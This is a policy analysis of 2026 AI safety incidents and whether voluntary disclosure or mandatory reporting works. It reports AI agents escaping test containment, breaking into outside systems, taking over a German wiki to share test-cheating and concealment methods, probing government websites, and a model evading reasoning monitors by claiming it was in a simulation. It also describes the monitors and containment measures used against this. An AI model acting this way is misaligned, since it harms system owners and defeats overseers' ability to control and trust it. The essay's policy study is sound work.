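An incident also occurred during a government test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Moving tests from companies to agencies would therefore not be enough to prevent such incidents.

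### Incidents that outsiders uncovered

On September 4 the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that AI agents had taken over a German programming wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had used it for about two months to share ways of cheating on tests and hiding their behaviour from people. The next day OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

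*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI staff had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, a narrower claim than the accusation, which concerned executives. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer.

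Within days, outside researchers had identified at least 12 other websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without permission (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (ABC News, 2026) adds that Transluce, an AI research lab, had brought some of the evidence to OpenAI.

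Transluce's researchers also found failed attempts to hack one American and one Canadian government website. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents aggressively probed sites belonging to the White House, the Pentagon and several other agencies. It found no case in which the agents obtained non-public information, and Transluce could not clearly attribute all of the activity to OpenAI.

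### What the June directives required

Neither directive would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google to prevent, disclose or respond to any of these incidents.

On prevention, Executive Order 14409 sets no standard for isolating a model during a company's own tests. The early access it offers is meant to measure how well a model can hack, which the companies were already doing when they lost control. NSPM-11's requirement that AI be controllable applies only to AI that a national security agency adopts.

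The order omits a national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. The administration had listed such a standard among its priorities about six months earlier.

The order's only relevant response measure is the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's agents had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which the clearinghouse could have helped get fixed elsewhere, but OpenAI had no duty to report it there. Neither directive required any federal agency to find out what had happened or to tell other developers to check their tests.

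### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused some of its most valuable work without a government order. Chief executive Sam Altman said in July that the attack had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*.

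OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives a longer list of changes. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models with no live internet connection and has its strongest models continually look for gaps in the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

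These are substantial changes, but the September pause shows that OpenAI's earlier fixes had not been enough. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, another model reached the internet when it should not have.

Anthropic added monitoring and set new conditions for contractors that test its models. It found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Separate monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because of the model's claim to be in a simulation. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic calls the newer models' rate concerning despite the improvement.

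On September 29 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord acknowledges that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense. Deadlines agreed in December made it more specific, but under the steps the article describes, an auditor who found a serious problem would report it to the company's own board.

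### Assessors inside the companies

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much an outside assessor depends on the company it is assessing. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans for fixing the problems. The investigators initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data, bringing the total to six days.

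OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It stands by its findings, but admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement while it was editing and negotiating redactions. A government investigator with a legal right of access would have much less reason to worry about being invited back.

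Anthropic gave METR better terms for its own incidents, with access to staff and to records from outside the incident period. The agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides can extend it. In a voluntary system, the thoroughness of an investigation therefore depends on what each company offers.

Both companies have since brought in assessors for longer periods. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

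These assessors can see internal models and training records that outsiders searching the web cannot. But Transluce did not need OpenAI's permission to find the activity on government websites, and it could publish its findings without OpenAI's review. It would be a loss if groups like Transluce gave up such independent work in exchange for access.

### The FTC and California

Governments also used existing laws. In October CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed an inquiry, begun in the summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The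 FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The FTC can compel companies to hand over evidence, which the June directives do not provide for. But it polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so its authority fits a company that misled customers about its safeguards better than one whose agents broke into a stranger's network. The agency also chose to open the inquiry, and different commissioners might not have.

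California sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports the state's argument that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A victory for the state would give every developer a strong financial reason to contain its tests. The suit could also force OpenAI to produce records it did not give to Ryan and Casar. But the suit could take years, and it concerns an attack that has already happened.

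Both actions may also make companies less willing to volunteer information. Anthropic found incidents that two of the victims had not noticed, published them and soon faced subpoenas. A company that had never searched its records would have had less to explain. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem, because companies would also face penalties for staying silent.

### Whether cooperation worked

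The optimistic reading is that the companies disclosed and corrected their failures faster than a regulator could have forced them to. Anthropic's case supports this reading best. The company published the results seven days after starting its search, and a rule requiring companies to report known incidents would have had no effect until someone looked for them. OpenAI also let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts of its agents' work and accepted delays to its most important projects.

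On a pessimistic reading, the public learned of these incidents through luck and goodwill. Anthropic searched for incidents because OpenAI had admitted responsibility for one, and OpenAI did so five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI would probably have discovered its responsibility anyway, since its own investigation had already found the stolen credentials. But if Hugging Face had not gone public first, it and OpenAI could have settled the matter privately.

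| Incident | Who found it | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later |
| Claude models in outside systems | Anthropic | Anthropic announced three incidents in July and a fourth by September |
| OpenAI's agents and the German wiki | Outside researchers; OpenAI has not said when it learned of it | The researchers published a report, and OpenAI confirmed it |
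| OpenAI's agents and government websites | OpenAI and Transluce | Both made findings public on September 25 |

The wiki case is the strongest evidence against the optimistic reading, because outsiders published the incident before the developer did, and the developer reportedly already knew about it. Companies may still disclose the incidents that matter most, since the wiki takeover did much less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, which Altman still described in late September as the most severe event. But the wiki agents had shared cheating methods on a hidden message board, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did in July. Minor incidents are useful mainly as warnings, and other developers can learn from them only if they are disclosed.

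Voluntary cooperation therefore worked fairly well for fixing problems that were already public, but poorly for getting them disclosed. This supports mandatory incident reporting more strongly than licensing of model releases, since most of these incidents happened in tests rather than in products on sale. OpenAI itself now favours mandatory national safety requirements, which Lehane (2026) called for on its behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, four days after the company confirmed the wiki incident.

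### What a reporting rule would have to cover

No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Nolan. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the deadlines in the accompanying code of practice are for security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki incident does not clearly fit either category.

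A rule based on the model's behaviour rather than the harm would cover the wiki case. For example, it could require developers to report whenever a model being tested writes to, or tries to break into, a system outside the test without the system owner's permission.

The rule could not reasonably cover every odd thing an agent does online. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, the first automated scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and the company eventually identified four serious incidents. If developers had to send all 9.2 million to an agency, officials would struggle to find those four. METR has suggested a similar kind of sorting, according to The Decoder, in which companies would log all incidents systematically and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

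Someone in government would also have to receive the reports and act on them. Tech Policy Press describes a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. That would have helped Ryan and Casar, who had to rely on OpenAI to answer a letter. Such reports would also make the new incident channel with China more useful, because American officials cannot explain an incident to Beijing if the company responsible has not told them about it.

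### Evidence still to come

The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki incident, but would not say when the report arrived. That date is the most useful missing fact. If OpenAI filed the report before the researchers published theirs, a legal duty got information out of the company that the American public and Congress did not have. Otherwise, the European law did no better than the voluntary American system.

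OpenAI could also say when it first learned of the wiki. The researchers saw the agents' activity stop abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI web addresses, which suggests that staff found it and shut it down. If that happened before July 8, OpenAI had a clear warning before it started the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

A fairer test of the whole industry would be to count the incidents that outsiders find and check how many the developers had already reported. Suppose researchers found 20 in a year from traces on public websites. If developers had reported 18 of them, a reporting law would add little. If they had reported five, most such incidents would stay hidden unless a researcher happened to find them. This method would miss incidents that leave no public trace, but METR's investigation at Anthropic and the documents the FTC has demanded could reveal some of those.
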